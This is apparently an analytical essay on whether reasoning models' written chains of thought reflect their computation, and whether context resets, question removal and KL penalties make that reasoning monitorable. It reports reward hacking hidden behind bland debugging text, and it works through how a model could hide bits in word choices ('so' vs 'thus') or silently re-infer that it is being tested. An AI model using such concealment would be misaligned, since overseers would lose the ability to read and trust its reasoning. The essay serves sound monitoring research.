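To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning in five ways. They deleted random tokens, replaced random characters, replaced digits, or cut text from the beginning or the end. They damaged between 20% and 100% of the text each way and measured how much the model's performance dropped. They then subtracted the drop for the model that kept the question in its context, so a positive result means that removing the question made the model more sensitive to the damage.

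One task was to continue Wikipedia articles. The model read 200 tokens, wrote 50 tokens of notes and then predicted the next 100 tokens from the notes alone. Averaged over the five kinds of damage, the extra loss in log-probability compared with the comparison model rose from 0.235 at the lowest level of damage to 0.981 at the highest. At the highest level, the probability fell by a factor about 2.7 times as large as in the comparison model. On the question-answering tests, the extra loss of accuracy averaged 8.9 points. It was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

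Arithmetic was the exception, since the model that kept the question lost 1.5 points more. Both models depended heavily on their text there, each losing about half of its correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced. The authors suggest that the contradiction between the correct numbers in the question and the damaged calculation may have hurt the model that kept the question.

Replacing digits barely changed the gap between the two models, adding 0.5 points on average across the question-answering tests and 0.030 in log-probability on Wikipedia. Both models therefore lost about the same amount, but that amount could be small or large, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the digits. ARC-Challenge texts probably contain few digits to damage, while arithmetic texts consist largely of digits that both models need.

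The comparison also exaggerates what training achieved. Suppose two models both get 80% with their reasoning intact, and either could get 50% from the question alone. Deleting all the reasoning lowers the score of the model that has the question to 50%, and the score of the model without it to roughly zero. Their drops in accuracy differ by 50 points even if both models learned to use their text in exactly the same way.

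A fairer test would give the question back to the model trained without it, damage the text again and check whether that model still relied on the text more than the comparison model did. Another would remove the question from the comparison model. Viteri and colleagues report neither test, so it is unclear whether their model would keep depending on its text if an operator left the question in view. As long as the system does remove the question, the dependence follows from the design and needs no perturbation test, because the answer can't use anything in the question that the text leaves out.

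The arithmetic result suggests that hard problems can create this dependence without any restriction. Even with the question in view, Llama apparently couldn't add fifteen numbers reliably without writing down the steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found the same dependence in small transformers that had to combine a long series of mathematical operations into one. They were always right with their chains of thought, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chains. The paper also proves limits on what any transformer can do without the content of its chain, and notes that none of these results require the chain to be readable.

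Removing the question increases a model's dependence on its written reasoning more for easier questions, which the model may be able to answer without reasoning. But if the model has already worked out the answer while reading the question, the text only needs to convey that answer, and the explanation around it may have no effect on the model's final answer.

The ARC-Challenge results are weak evidence of this. Cutting text from the beginning added 43.9 points of loss, while cutting it from the end added only 6.9, so the information needed for the final step probably came early in the text. The model may have stated its answer first and justified it afterwards, but Viteri and colleagues print no ARC-Challenge example that would show whether it did.

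### What the final step uses

In the printed arithmetic and frog examples, the trained model's text states the answer outright, so the final step could copy it. This weakens the evidence from another test, in which Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K texts to three other models. As Llama's training progressed, its texts made the correct answers more likely for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. They argue that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the reasoning must be in ordinary language. But GPT-2 could use the sentence about 108 pounds without following the steps before it. The test shows that the texts convey the answer in a form other models can use, but not that the steps are sound or that the wording hides nothing else.

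Models seem to do more with written reasoning than copy the answer from it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed sentences such as "therefore the answer is C" from chains of thought before another model read them, and accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the answer's keywords with those of a wrong option, the second model chose that option only 6–8% of the time. However, they did not test chains written to replace the question, and Viteri's very short texts may give a model less to work with besides the answer.

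Even when the answer depends on the text, it may not depend on the sentences a person would read most closely. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, altered the reasoning of three large open models and made each one answer immediately. On competition mathematics, replacing every digit with a blank symbol reduced accuracy to zero, while replacing every letter raised it by 4.7 points. The models could answer from equations and numbers alone, so they apparently didn't need the prose explaining why a step was justified.

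This result doesn't extend to every subject. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the lines of the reasoning lowered one model's score on programming problems from 55.9% to 46.3%, although they state that shuffling lowers scores by less than half a point across all three of their subjects. They also normally left the question visible to the model. Still, an overseer looking for a suspicious motive would search the prose, and these experiments suggest that in mathematics a model can get its answer without that prose.

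A model can also give an answer that contradicts its written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 55–78% of cases on GSM8K problems, the model never recovered from the error in its written reasoning, yet its final answer was correct. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20 as the answer, but the model then answered $18.

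The same pattern appeared when Phan and colleagues masked the question and left only the damaged reasoning. The models could presumably recover the right numbers from other parts of the text and redo the calculation internally. So a model with only the text to work from does not necessarily follow its steps. The models rarely reached a correct answer after making their own mistakes (fewer than 2% of cases), so the inserted errors may have been unusually easy to spot.

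### Enough for the answer, but not a record of the computation

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their model could work out an answer while reading the question and then write a correct explanation that it didn't use to find the answer. They consider this unlikely because the KL penalty and the length limit restrict what the model can write. But a length limit does little to prevent a short explanation after the fact, and the KL penalty favours natural-looking text, which such an explanation usually is. Their better argument is that some problems are too hard to solve while reading. This is convincing for the fifteen-number sums, but much less so for a science question whose answer is already in the model's weights.

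There is some direct evidence that written and internal reasoning can diverge. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked how strongly a model's activations favoured each answer as it wrote. In one case, its activations already favoured one answer while the written derivation computed a different value. In another, a model wrote out a proof that a minimum was 16, and its activations favoured 16 only when it stated the conclusion. How well the text matches the computation seems to vary from problem to problem, so it isn't safe to assume either a match or a mismatch.

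Removing the question rules out at least one kind of empty reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems paired with the worked reasoning for unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid derivation but still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds. If they had to answer without seeing the question, reasoning for an unrelated problem would be useless unless it encoded the right answer.

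Viteri and colleagues tested the texts only on language models, although a human reader was part of the original motivation. An earlier version of the paper, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, describes a sender whose message helps a receiver predict what comes next. In an appendix to the later version, they imagine an AI guarding a diamond with a camera. They would train it to write messages that let a person predict future camera images, even when the person couldn't otherwise tell whether the diamond was still there. A text that helps GPT-2 predict an answer might help a person too, but a person also needs to notice when the message is misleading.

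### Hiding the prompt only during training

Removing the question every time may be impractical for an assistant that needs to refer back to long instructions. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried to teach the same dependence during training while leaving the prompt in place when the model is in use, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. In their most direct method, the model writes its reasoning and answer normally, but when training updates the model, an attention mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt.

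The mask is a weaker barrier than Viteri's, which makes the model compute new activations from the text alone. With the mask, the answer tokens can still attend to the reasoning tokens' old activations, which can carry information from the prompt that isn't in the written reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also give a formal definition of what the text should achieve. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer, they call a chain of thought complete if

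$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

This means the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already has the text. Removing the question enforces this at the final step, but the text may still not be complete in the everyday sense. For example, a misleading hint in the prompt could lead the model to write a false derivation that ends at the hinted number. The text would then fully determine the answer without mentioning the hint.

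In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and its reasoning rarely contained the guessed number. The attention mask and three related methods all made the number appear more often. This measure can overstate how openly the model relies on the guess, because it would also count a false derivation that ends at the guess, or a correct calculation when the guess is right.

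A second experiment provides clearer evidence. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs but could earn the reward by listing the expected outputs of the visible tests. All the 4-billion-parameter models learned to do this, passing nearly all visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning described general debugging and almost never showed the list. The attention mask didn't stop the cheating, but with it the reasoning often showed the list, which made the cheating easier for an overseer to find.

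One related method blocks only the training signal that would strengthen the direct path from prompt to answer, but it did not make the cheating visible. Results were most stable when only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to weight updates. Jia and colleagues also tried this method on harder mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. When they added wrong hints at test time, the model followed them about as often as the ordinarily trained model did, but about 90% of its reasoning in those cases reflected the hint at least implicitly.

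They couldn't test the attention mask in that experiment because it doesn't work with the usual memory-saving way of computing attention, so its memory use grows with the square of the length. Deleting the question avoids this problem because it only shortens the input to the final step. But Viteri and colleagues did this only with texts of up to 150 tokens, and neither team has trained a model to answer without the question after reasoning as long as Delethink's.

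## What a context reset removes, and what can still go unwritten

At each chunk boundary, Delethink keeps the question in context but discards the old cached activations of the text that carries over. The attention mask of Jia and colleagues leaves those activations in place. Discarding them could make the reasoning more explicit, depending on how much a model can keep without writing it down.

### One boundary, step by step

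Aghajohari and colleagues' published code uses chunks of 8,192 tokens and a carryover of 4,096, which the paper rounds to 8,000 and 4,000. If the model has written 8,192 tokens of reasoning and hasn't finished, the system stops it, clears the cache and builds a new prompt, which the model reads from the beginning.

| Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|
| The question | Still there |
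| Reasoning tokens 1–100 | Still there, and their activations come out the same |
| Reasoning tokens 101–4,096 | Gone, along with their activations |
| Reasoning tokens 4,097–8,192 | Still there as text, but with different activations |
| The model's weights | Unchanged |

The change in the fourth row matters because activations can hold conclusions the model never wrote. Suppose the model's activations begin to favour 16 as the answer around token 3,000, although it hasn't written 16 anywhere. At token 5,000 it writes "now the second case". The activations at those words may favour 16 too, because attention lets them use information from token 3,000. After the reset, the model reads "now the second case" without the earlier passage, and the preference for 16 disappears unless the question and the carried text produce it again.

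The cache is not a separate memory, however. A token's activations depend only on the weights and on the text up to that token, so a model that rereads exactly the same text gets the same activations again, apart from rounding. Rereading removes information only because some of the earlier text is missing. If $D$ is the deleted text together with all the old activations, $F$ is everything the model writes after the reset, $q$ is the question with the 100 opening tokens, and $c$ is the carried text, then

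$$I(D; F \mid q, c) = 0$$

Once you know the question and the carried text, the deleted material $D$ provides no further information about what the model will write next. Jia and colleagues train a model to make a similar quantity small, but here it is exactly zero because the system has deleted $D$.

Other ways of limiting memory don't have this property. With sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but the system never clears the cache. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that information from outside the window can persist implicitly in the tokens still inside it. Each layer can move information forward by up to one window, so a model with 30 layers and a window of 4,000 tokens could in principle carry unwritten information across 120,000 tokens.

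A reset also restarts the numbering of token positions, which a model may use to judge how long it has been reasoning. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran the R1-Distill models in chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the models almost never finished within their budget. The paper attributes this partly to the restarted positions, which it says bias the models towards continuing. If so, these models normally rely on information that they never write down, and resets remove it.

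### Why the benefit might come free

The case for resets as a safety measure follows from the equation. After the system deletes text, the model keeps a conclusion it drew from that text only if it wrote the conclusion in the part that carries over. Aghajohari and colleagues make nearly the same point when they compare Delethink with sliding windows, writing that because no cached activations survive, "any necessary info must be written into the carried *textual* state".

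The researchers described how the method works and made no claim about safety. But a company that adopts resets to save money would get the more explicit reasoning at no extra cost. Some writers on AI safety call this a "negative alignment tax", meaning a safety measure that also improves the product, so companies would adopt it even if they didn't care about safety.

Emmons and colleagues state that for monitoring to work, whenever a model successfully carries out a harmful action that requires reasoning, its chain of thought must contain the incriminating reasoning in a form the monitor can read. Resets seem to help with this when the reasoning is long. In Delethink's main setup, a model that took 50,000 tokens to work out a scheme would go through eleven resets, and at each one it would lose any part of the scheme that it hadn't written down and couldn't work out again.

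Training could strengthen the effect. An attempt is more likely to fail if the reset removes a conclusion the model still needs, so reinforcement learning should favour attempts that write such conclusions down. It should also favour attempts that state the model's real reasons, because after the reset the model can continue only from the reasons it wrote. Since nobody grades the text itself, training doesn't teach the model to fool a monitor.

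This is a good argument, and activations are indeed lost under this design. Its weakness is that it assumes a model must either write down each conclusion or lose it.

### What a model can work out again

A model can also recompute a conclusion after each reset. Suppose a coding agent's instructions mention a folder called "eval_sandbox", and the model infers from this that someone is probably testing it. The instructions come back after every reset, so the model can make the same inference eleven times in 50,000 tokens without writing it down. A habit or goal acquired in training is even easier to keep, because it is in the weights, which a reset doesn't change.

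A reset puts pressure on the model to write down a conclusion only if the model will need it later, reached it from text that is now gone, and can't easily reach it again. The thirtieth intermediate value in a long calculation meets all three conditions. The suspicion of being tested meets only one, and so might a general willingness to cheat, yet an overseer usually cares more about these two than about the intermediate value. The argument is stronger for an elaborate plan built on many earlier findings, which a model probably couldn't reconstruct from the question alone.

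Resets also change nothing within a chunk, where the model has full attention and an intact cache, as in ordinary reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues compare 8,000 tokens to about 20 textbook pages, which is plenty of room for the model to form a conclusion without writing it down, act on it and finish using it before the next boundary. If a model answers in fewer than 8,192 tokens, it never reaches a boundary, and its reasoning is the same as it would have been without Delethink.

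Existing models keep most of their accuracy when they reason in chunks, even without training for it, which can be read as good news for monitoring. If a model loses its old activations every few thousand tokens and still solves about as many problems, those activations evidently held little that it needed and couldn't get from the text or the question. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that people also reason this way, carrying results forward in "spelled-out thoughts", and that models picked up the pattern from human writing. If so, the models' reasoning was already fairly explicit, and the resets only reveal this.

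A less encouraging explanation is that the models didn't need the deleted material in any form. They may have rederived it from the question, or the last few thousand tokens may have been enough to continue the calculation because the earlier steps no longer mattered. Their success would then depend on the kind of problems tested and wouldn't tell us how much of their reasoning the models write down.

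The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, and the answer probably differs between tasks. With 8,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models did as well carrying 1,000 tokens as carrying 7,000. This fits the second reading better, because the last 1,000 tokens of a calculation are unlikely to restate everything before them. With 4,000-token chunks, however, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on most tests when it carried more text. The losses on crosswords also suggest that models sometimes need earlier facts they haven't restated. It would help to delete the carryover entirely, give the model the same number of tokens to finish, and measure how often it still reaches the answer, but Aghajohari and colleagues don't report such a test.

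On either reading, the models could already cope with resets, so a company has no reason to expect that switching them on will by itself make the reasoning more explicit. Training might not add much either. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write down a conclusion only if some attempts fail because it wasn't written down, so the model has little to learn from when losing old text rarely causes a failure.

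### How much can cross a boundary

The amount of text that crosses a boundary sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, a carryover of $m$ tokens can hold at most

$$m \log_2 |V|$$

bits. Many open models have vocabularies of roughly 130,000 tokens, which gives about 17 bits per token. Delethink's 4,096 carried tokens can therefore hold almost 70,000 bits. In the school-mathematics experiments of Viteri and colleagues, where the model had to answer from a text of at most 100 tokens, the limit was 1,700 bits, about 41 times less. Delethink's 100 opening tokens alone have as much capacity as Viteri's entire text, which must also use some of that capacity to convey the question.

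Real text carries much less than 17 bits per token because most words are fairly predictable from the ones before, and the KL penalty in Viteri's training helps keep them predictable. But hidden information can take up very few bits. It takes one bit to encode whether the model thinks it is being tested, and about ten to encode an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. Even Viteri's shortest texts, at 50 tokens, have room for either.

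Viteri and colleagues recognise this limitation. In their Wikipedia experiment, the notes are only half as long as the passage they help to predict, so the model can't simply store the passage in them. In question answering, the answer would easily fit in the notes, so they rely instead on the problems being too hard for the model to solve while reading them. A tight limit on length therefore doesn't guarantee that the notes contain reasoning, though it does mean a person can read all of them in under a minute.

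With Delethink, an overseer who reads only the text carried between chunks and the closing stretch after the last boundary saves little reading. In every chunk after the first, the model writes at most 4,096 new tokens, and the system carries over the last 4,096 tokens of what it wrote, so all the new text in a full chunk is carried over. Across five full chunks, the overseer would skip only tokens 101 to 4,096 of the first chunk and would still read 20,580 of 24,576 tokens, or 84%. With 23 chunks, the figure is 96%.

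A context reset does reduce how much an overseer must read to see all the reasoning text available to the model in its last chunk. The final answer can depend only on the question, the 100 opening tokens, the last carryover and what the model wrote after it. That is at most about 8,300 tokens of reasoning, which is a third of the full trace in the five-chunk setup and about a twelfth with 23 chunks. But that text may include a line such as "we showed earlier that x = 5", and the derivation may be several chunks back.

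If the system carried over only the last 1,000 tokens of each 8,000-token chunk, the overseer would have less to read at each boundary. But those tokens would be whatever the model was writing when it ran out of room, perhaps halfway through checking a fraction, rather than a summary of the chunk.

Keeping activations instead of text would raise the limit. *KV-PRM* (2026), a paper on using the cache of activations to judge a model's answers, makes a simplifying assumption about how models represent concepts. Under that assumption, it proves that the cache can hold at least on the order of $d / \log |V|$ times as much information per position as text, where $d$ is the length of the model's vectors and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. For vectors of 2,000 numbers and 17 bits per token, that ratio is over 100. This figure is only a rough guide because the result leaves out a constant factor,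 and a model may use only a small part of the cache's capacity.

### Separating words from activations

If a model's old activations hold conclusions that aren't in the text, removing or replacing those activations should change what the model does even when the text stays the same. Most experiments on written reasoning can't test this because they edit the text.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with about 2.9 million continuations. They used nine open reasoning models and 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as paraphrasing the text so far or adding a correct step from another model. Others replaced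 the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, scattered random characters through it, or added a false fact or a wrong calculation. They then had the model continue from the altered text eight times and counted the problem as solved if at least five continuations gave the right answer.

The models nearly always recovered. After reading a paragraph on slavery and the American Constitution in the middle of a problem about a two-digit number, one wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was on a different subject and went back to the problem. The results were similar on 231 science and 326 logic problems. Recovery was weaker for the smallest model and when the change came early.

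The models could often start again, because the question stayed in view throughout and they had already shown they could solve these problems. Their recovery is therefore weak evidence that they don't depend much on their written reasoning. Recovery also took a lot of extra text. With what the models wrote after the Wikipedia paragraph, the full reasoning was at least 50% longer than the original for every model, and several times longer for the smallest.

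On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that it did. Normally about 15% of a model's sentences expressed doubt about what it had just written, but after a paraphrase the figure was under 8%. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22% to 62% less on average than they had originally, while the other two wrote more than three times as much.

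A rewritten carryover, such as a summary, could keep every fact and still lower accuracy by leaving out phrases like "wait, let me check". Delethink avoids this by copying the text word for word. Phrases that seem like filler evidently influence how the model continues, so an overseer who looks only for facts could also miss part of what affects its next steps.

The paraphrase changed both the words and their activations, so the experiment can't show which caused the loss. The same study includes a test closer to a reset. Von Recum and colleagues stopped one model 30% of the way through and had a different model continue from the text alone, without the first model's activations. QwQ-32B, a strong model, solved 97.1% of problems when it continued from the text of R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model, and 99.3% when it continued from its own. The small model solved 67.1% from the strong model's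 text and 65.3% from its own.

So a model can continue from reasoning whose original activations are gone, which fits Delethink's results. But the small model's gain of nearly two points is tiny given how much better the other model was. Either the first 30% of the text contained little useful progress, or the small model couldn't use it. Either way, the result depended far more on the model that finished the work than on the text it received.

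Identical text normally produces identical activations, so researchers have to edit the cache directly to change the activations while keeping the words fixed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) did this with models that process a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots look the same whatever the question is. The researchers copied the cached activations at the dots from one problem into another without changing the text. In a version where the model had to compute a value and not just recall it, this changed the answer 34.7% of the time. The model gave the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time, so the transplant mostly disrupted the original calculation without completely replacing it. The activations at the dots still clearly affected the answer, and nobody could have learned anything about the calculation by reading the dots.

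A Delethink reset probably wouldn't stop this if the dots were in the carryover. The new prompt contains the question followed by the carried text, so the model could repeat the same hidden calculation as it processes the dots again. A reset removes only what depended on the deleted text. Viteri's design also removes the question, so a row of dots would be useless to the model.

The cache at an ordinary written token can carry a preference that the token doesn't reveal. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines how a model picks a number when any choice would be acceptable. The researchers made a small change inside the model just before it answered. The model wrote the digit 1 with or without the change, but the change affected whether it went on to make 17 or 15. They then kept the written 1 and swapped parts of the cache between the two versions. Swapping only the values moved the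 model's preference about 54% of the way from one number to the other, while swapping only the keys moved it about 14%. No partial swap made the model write 15 where it would have written 17, though some could restore 17. Because the researchers created the difference artificially, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

The effect also appears in *ATTUNER* (2026), which deals with agents that save time by reusing the cached activations of passages they have already processed. In one example, a small Qwen3 model answered correctly when it had read each passage in its full context, but wrongly when the system had processed the passages separately and then combined their caches, even with the token positions corrected. The words were the same, but their activations did not reflect the surrounding text. Delethink's carried tokens lose their connection to the deleted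 text in a similar way, although the model rereads them together with the question.

The strongest effects of this kind come from models that don't write their reasoning. *SCIT* (2026) tested small models, about the size of GPT-2, that reason in vectors. Swapping the cached values in the middle to late layers made a model give the answer to a different problem. Because the reasoning isn't in text, the cache has to hold it. Models that write their reasoning presumably fall between these models and one whose cache adds nothing to its text, but these experiments don't show where.

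To measure how much a model's old activations contribute beyond the words, researchers could stop it at a Delethink boundary and continue in two ways from the same question and carried text. In one, the carried tokens would keep their old activations, and in the other the model would recompute them from the question and carried text alone. Any difference in accuracy or in the answers would show what the old activations had contributed. Comparing Delethink with ordinary reasoning doesn't show this, because in ordinary reasoning the model also has access to the deleted text.

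### The missing comparison

Training experiments could show fairly directly whether resets make reasoning easier to monitor. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems, with the same reward and the same total number of tokens. One copy would reason with resets and the other with its full context. Researchers would then score both for monitorability. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

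The closest is about length. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS 120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. They had another model grade the text on the 0–4 scales of Emmons and colleagues, and combined legibility and coverage into one score by taking the square root of their product. The results were:

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
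|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The drops are modest, about 8% on the science questions and 2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But they are consistent, and they came from a change that developers make to save money. Shorter reasoning can be enough for the model and still leave out steps that a reader needs.

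Anwar and colleagues then recovered part of the loss with further training that rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. On GPQA-Diamond, this restored 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in length. On AIME, it restored only 24% and kept 73%. This repair would have been unnecessary if the free-benefit argument held for every way of saving compute.

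Unlike a length penalty, resets limit what the model can see, not how much it can write. Delethink's model can use its whole budget and loses nothing by spelling things out, which is a reason to expect less harm than Anwar and colleagues found. With a much smaller carryover, however, the model would have to fit what it needs into less space, and the pressure would begin to resemble that of a length penalty. The results on length therefore don't predict whether the copy trained with resets would score higher or lower.

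A first version of the comparison could take little compute, because Aghajohari and colleagues have already trained a suitable pair, the Delethink model and the ordinary 24,000-token model, from the same starting point and on the same problems. It would make sense to run each model with and without resets, because a difference that appears only with resets would come from how the model runs, not from what it learned.

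Legibility and coverage scores alone wouldn't be enough, because good reasoning models already score close to the maximum on both, leaving little room for improvement. Competition mathematics also gives a model nothing to conceal. A better test would include problems with a misleading hint or a way to cheat, and would measure how often a monitor detects from the text that the model used it. Some hints should be in the question, where they remain after every reset, and others should come up only during the reasoning, where a reset can delete them. If resets make reasoning more explicit as predicted, a model trained with them should mention the hints that come up during reasoning more often than before, and those in the question about as often.

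## How training shapes the text that is carried forward

In bounded-context reasoning, the same model writes the carried text at the end of one chunk and reads it at the start of the next, so the reasoning can succeed even if no one else understands it. Whether people can still read the text after training depends on how the model wrote beforehand and on what the training rewards.

### A message with one reader

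Delethink's training rewards only the final answer. Leaving out some technical corrections, Aghajohari and colleagues derive this update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \nabla \ln \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x_l, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

Here $x_l$ is the prompt at the start of chunk $l$, which includes the carried text, $y_{l,t}$ is the $t$-th token the model writes in that chunk, and $A$ is the attempt's score compared with other attempts at the same problem. A carried sentence enters the update twice. In the chunk where the model wrote it, it is part of $y$, so a successful attempt makes the model more likely to write such a sentence again. In the next chunk it is part of $x$, so the same success makes the model more likely to respond to it the same way. The model therefore learns to write a phrase and to respond to it at the same time, as two people might when developing a private shorthand.

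Suppose one attempt reaches a chunk boundary with the sentence "The even case is finished and gives 14 pairs, so only odd n remains", while another has "ev done 14, odd". If both end in the right answer, they get the same score. Nothing in the reward favours the full sentence or would stop the shorthand from shrinking further.

Resets do discourage shorthand that a model defines while reasoning. If the model decides in its first chunk to write "Q" for the odd case, the definition is gone by the third chunk, and a bare "Q" in the carried text may be useless. With the full context, the model could have looked it up. But a convention learned in training survives every reset because it is in the model's weights. An overseer would probably also find the learned convention harder to decode, because nothing in the full trace explains it.

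Shorthand also has to help before training will favour it. It might help on long problems, because an attempt that uses up its 24,000 tokens without answering earns nothing. Delethink's training also averages over the length of each attempt, so a token in a correct attempt of 6,000 tokens gets four times the weight of a token in an equally successful attempt of 24,000. Training therefore reinforces the wording of short successes more strongly, but it also discourages the wording of long failures less, so the overall effect on style is hard to predict. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the same paper uses the same kind of averaging.

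The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this situation with the history of English. Old English lost most of its word endings, but children still had to understand their parents, and a stricter word order made up for the loss. A chain of thought has no such listeners to slow its changes. The comparison probably overstates the danger for short training runs, because a model that already reasons well in English doesn't need a new language, and training can reinforce a better one only after the model happens to produce it.

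### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers can slow such changes with a KL penalty. For a question $q$ and the texts $c$ that the trained model $\pi$ writes in response, it measures

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(c \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid q)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty is zero if the two models write every text with the same probability, and it grows when the trained model prefers text that the reference model would rarely write.

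Viteri and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.1 and credit it, along with the general tendencies of gradient descent, with discouraging private codes. A small calculation shows what that weight can do. Imagine that the trained model always writes a code word at a point where the reference model would write it once in 10,000 times. The penalty for that word is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2, which the weight reduces to 0.92. Since the training rescales its rewards to a standard deviation of one, the code word would have to improve an attempt by roughly nine-tenths of a standard deviation to be worth using. (This assumes that the penalty adds up over the tokens, as the definition implies.)

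A model could also hide a message in its choice between "so" and "thus", where the reference model is equally likely to write either. The penalty for always choosing the word that fits the message is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, per choice, which the weight reduces to 0.07. Each choice carries one bit, so ten choices could encode an AIME answer, and their total penalty would be smaller than that for the single strange word.

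A KL penalty therefore works much better against text that looks odd than against hidden messages in text that looks normal. Schulz (2025) makes a similar argument in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, and adds that the penalty could make hidden messages more likely because it discourages the more visible alternative. By the calculation above, the penalty does slightly penalise meanings hidden within conventional language, although Schulz writes that it would not.

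Viteri's experiments don't show how much the penalty contributed, because none of the training variants in the paper or its appendices isolates it. The evidence that other models can use the texts comes from training that included the penalty, so it doesn't show whether they could use texts produced without it. A natural next step would be to train with the penalty's weight set to zero and repeat the test on GPT-2.

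Other parts of the method may also have kept the text readable. Viteri and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and froze the rest of the model, which limits how much its behaviour can change. They also trained on texts of at most 150 tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues trained all of their model's weights on reasoning of up to 24,000 tokens. If one team's texts were easier to read than the other's, the KL penalty would be only one of several possible explanations.

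Delethink's training objective includes a KL penalty, but the researchers set its weight to zero, both for Delethink and for the ordinary long-reasoning model they compared it with. They describe this as recent practice and cite DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, for the claim that removing the penalty gives the best performance. The choice therefore comes from general training practice rather than from the resets, and a developer could restore the penalty without changing the chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues don't report how restoring it would affect accuracy.

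Schulz, writing in the same month as the first version of their paper, says that reasoning models typically do have a KL penalty, and cites DeepSeek's R1, an earlier model. Both descriptions could be accurate for the training recipes they refer to, but neither establishes what the largest companies do.

Delethink trains without a KL penalty, but it does limit each training step. Once a token's probability has risen by a factor of 1.26 within a step, the model gets no further credit for raising it. This stops sudden jumps but not gradual change. A code word that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 could in principle reach 90% in about 40 steps of that size, and the run had 1,000 steps. A KL penalty would pull the model back towards its starting point throughout the run.

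Experiments have shown that training a model to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts can teach it to stop writing them while it continues to misbehave. A KL penalty doesn't directly create this incentive, because it penalizes unfamiliar text regardless of whether the text looks suspicious.

The penalty for departing from the reference model's text can still favour concealment indirectly when the model learns to do something the reference model would not have done. Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tests by listing the expected outputs. At that point, the reference model might write "I'll just list the expected outputs" once in 1,000 times and a bland remark about debugging once in ten. Always writing the admission incurs a penalty of 6.9, while always writing the bland remark incurs 2.3. With a weight of 0.1, the weighted penalty is 0.46 higher for the admission. Staying close to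 the reference model's text keeps the language familiar, but that language may describe what the reference model would have done instead of what this model is doing.

### Summaries in place of copied text

Delethink copies whatever the model was writing when a chunk filled up, so any passage of reasoning can become the carryover. In other designs, the model writes a summary for the next chunk. The summary gives an overseer a definite place to look, but the model has to decide what to leave out.

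*InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between reasoning and summarising. In each round, the model sees the question and its latest summary, reasons for a while, and writes a new summary that replaces the old one. The system then deletes the reasoning. When the model is ready to answer, it writes a conclusion instead of a summary.

The training used no reward. The researchers took 220,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and cut them at the ends of sentences or paragraphs into segments of up to 4,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, summarised the segments, and the models learned to imitate the segments and summaries. There were 333,000 training examples, one per segment. A solution with $n$ segments has $n-1$ summaries, so the data contained about 113,000 summaries, and at least about 107,000 solutions had none.

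After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.9% after training on the uncut solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 53.0% and 43.9%. However, a 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with summaries on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The main results cover accuracy, length and speed. The size of the model that wrote the training summaries made no significant difference to performance. This could mean that even a small model can summarise a mathematical argument well, or that the final answer doesn't depend much on the quality of the summary. In the second case, accuracy would reveal little about what the summaries omit.

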